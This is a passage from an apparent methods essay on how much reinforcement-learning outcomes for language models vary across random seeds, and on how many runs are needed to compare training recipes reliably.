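Li and colleagues attribute this to a feedback effect in the shared parameters. At the start, the reward doesn't push the policy towards either token, but any small imbalance in the network grows exponentially while the model is still learning the task. Noise matters only if it is large compared with the initial imbalance. If the noise is normally distributed, it reverses the outcome about 2% of the time when the imbalance is twice the noise's standard deviation, and about 25% of the time when the imbalance is two-thirds of the standard deviation.

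The one exception fits this account. For one class in one model, all eight exact-gradient runs collapsed onto the same token, but two of the eight GRPO runs collapsed onto the other one. The collapse was unusually slow in that class. Noise should also matter more when the starting policy is perfectly balanced. In the simulation by Lochab and colleagues, which started with three equally likely answers, each answer came to dominate in at least one run.

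The winning token matched the model's average initial preference in only five of nine cases, so the imbalance that decided the winner lay elsewhere in the network. Because the two tokens are equally good, the experiment concerns mode collapse rather than escape from a worse policy. It does show that repeated runs from one pretrained model can agree even though their result doesn't predict what another pretrained model would do.

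### When training has little to escape from

Large code-training runs also agreed closely across seeds in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026). Zheng, Chambon and colleagues trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to write programs under rewards that differed in the size of the test inputs. For three of these rewards, they repeated the training with three seeds at each model size.

After 6,000 steps, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 61.7% of benchmark problems on the first attempt when the reward used only small inputs, and 61.6% when it used all the tests. The standard deviations between seeds were 0.5 and 0.2 percentage points, respectively. For the smaller model, they were about 0.7 to 1.0 points.

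The types of failure varied more. With all the tests, 49.0% of the larger model's programs for hard problems failed because they were incorrect (standard deviation 3.3 points), compared with 37.5% (standard deviation 0.7 points) with small inputs only. Even so, the differences between rewards were much larger than those between seeds.

These models had already learned to write working programs through supervised training, so they probably had no low-effort mode to leave. The runs show that reinforcement learning can be consistent across seeds, but they do not test whether some runs would escape such a mode while others stayed in it. Three successes with a single recipe are also compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate as high as 63%.

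### Why averages mislead

Suppose each run of a training recipe is equally likely to end with a score of 0 or 0.8. The average is 0.4, a score that no run achieves. If two research groups each train three runs of this recipe, there is a 22% chance that their averages will differ by at least 0.53. Readers who saw only the averages might conclude that one group had a much better method.

An average can also rise either because more runs succeed or because the successful runs score higher. O'Keeffe's basic recipe averaged 0.30 and the curriculum 0.63 across all runs, compared with 0.47 and 0.83 across successful runs only. Reporting both the share of successes and the scores within each cluster shows that most of the gain came from higher scores in the upper cluster.

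The most common score can mislead in the opposite way by jumping when little has changed. Outside reinforcement learning, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained small language models to add numbers and to count. They used 200 seeds per model size for addition and 250 for counting, far more than any of the reinforcement-learning studies above. When the models were tested on longer examples than they had seen in training, the runs at many sizes formed two clusters, one of failures and one of successes.

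As the addition models grew, the most common score jumped from low to high, while the share of successful runs and their average accuracy mostly rose gradually. The jump occurred when successful runs became slightly more common than failed ones. Someone who trained only one model at each size could easily mistake the jump for a sudden new ability.

As the networks became wider, average accuracy over all runs fell for a while and then recovered, but average accuracy among successful runs kept improving. Counting the successful runs showed that the fall came entirely from a lower chance of success.

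Zhao and colleagues also consider whether the scoring method creates the clusters. Their main score counts an answer as correct only if every symbol is correct. If errors on different digits are independent, a model that gets 99% of digits right gives a perfect 40-digit answer 67% of the time, while one that gets 90% right does so only 1.5% of the time. A modest spread in skill can therefore look like a division between success and failure. The same can happen in reinforcement learning when the reward requires a long answer to be entirely correct.

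These models learned from fixed examples, so their clusters also show that seeds can split even when a model does not generate its own training data.

### How many runs a comparison needs

If a recipe has a true escape chance of 50%, three runs will all have the same outcome a quarter of the time, half of those with every run escaping and half with none. If the escape chance is 80%, all three will have the same outcome more than half the time. Rare failures take many more runs to find. If 10% of runs fail, an experiment needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

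Small samples also leave the escape chance very uncertain. O'Keeffe's three escapes in five runs are compatible with a true chance from about 15% to 95%. The table shows roughly how many runs each recipe needs for Fisher's exact test to detect a difference in escape chance 80% of the time at the 5% significance level.

| Escape chance, first recipe | Escape chance, second recipe | Runs per recipe |
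|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 80% | 13 |
| 50% | 90% | 25 |
| 50% | 75% | 66 |
| 20% | 40% | 91 |
| 60% | 75% | 165 |

The last row uses the escape shares observed for O'Keeffe's two recipes, 60% and 75%. O'Keeffe suggests at least 20 seeds per group, but the test would reliably detect only a rise from 60% to nearly 100% with 20. The row above uses the shares of 20% and 40% observed in the experiment that changed the bricklayer's initial effort, which had ten runs per group.

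Recording when each run escapes makes better use of the same runs. If one recipe's escape rate is always r times the other's, a comparison of waiting times needs about

4(1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln r)²

escapes in total for the same chance of detection. For r = 2, that is about 65. Suppose training stops when half the runs of the slower recipe have escaped. With twice the escape rate, 75% of the other recipe's runs will have escaped by then. A comparison of final outcomes would need 66 runs per recipe, but a comparison of waiting times would need about 53. If every run continued until it escaped, 33 per recipe would be enough.

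Runs with no escapes still put an upper bound on the escape rate. If the rate is constant, the mean escape time is, with 95% confidence, at least a third of the total steps across all runs. Ten runs of 2,000 steps with no escapes therefore imply a mean of at least about 6,700 steps. A single run of 20,000 steps would give the same bound, but ten separate runs are safer if the starting point might affect the escape rate.

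All these calculations treat runs as independent. If they share a pretrained model or a set of training data, their outcomes may be correlated. With N runs in equal groups of m and a correlation ρ between outcomes within a group, the number of independent runs that would give the same precision is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For 24 runs from three pretrained models, the effective sample size is 24 if the starting model makes no difference, about 5 if ρ = 0.5, and 3 if the starting model fully determines the outcome. In that last case, we would learn more from a fourth pretrained model than from a hundred more seeds on the first three.

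Researchers often plan comparisons of average scores with a different formula. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used it for supervised fine-tuning after three runs that differed only in seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. To detect a difference d between two recipes 90% of the time, each needs about

2(3.24σ/d)²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. Their estimate of 4.4 points for σ gives 11 runs per recipe for a difference of 6.3 points and 40 for a difference of 3.2.

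However, three runs give a poor estimate of σ. Even if the scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for σ is about 2.3 to 28 points, so the required number of runs could be anywhere from 3 to about 400, rather than 11. If the low score belongs to a separate cluster, σ depends mostly on how often runs fail, which can barely be estimated from three runs.
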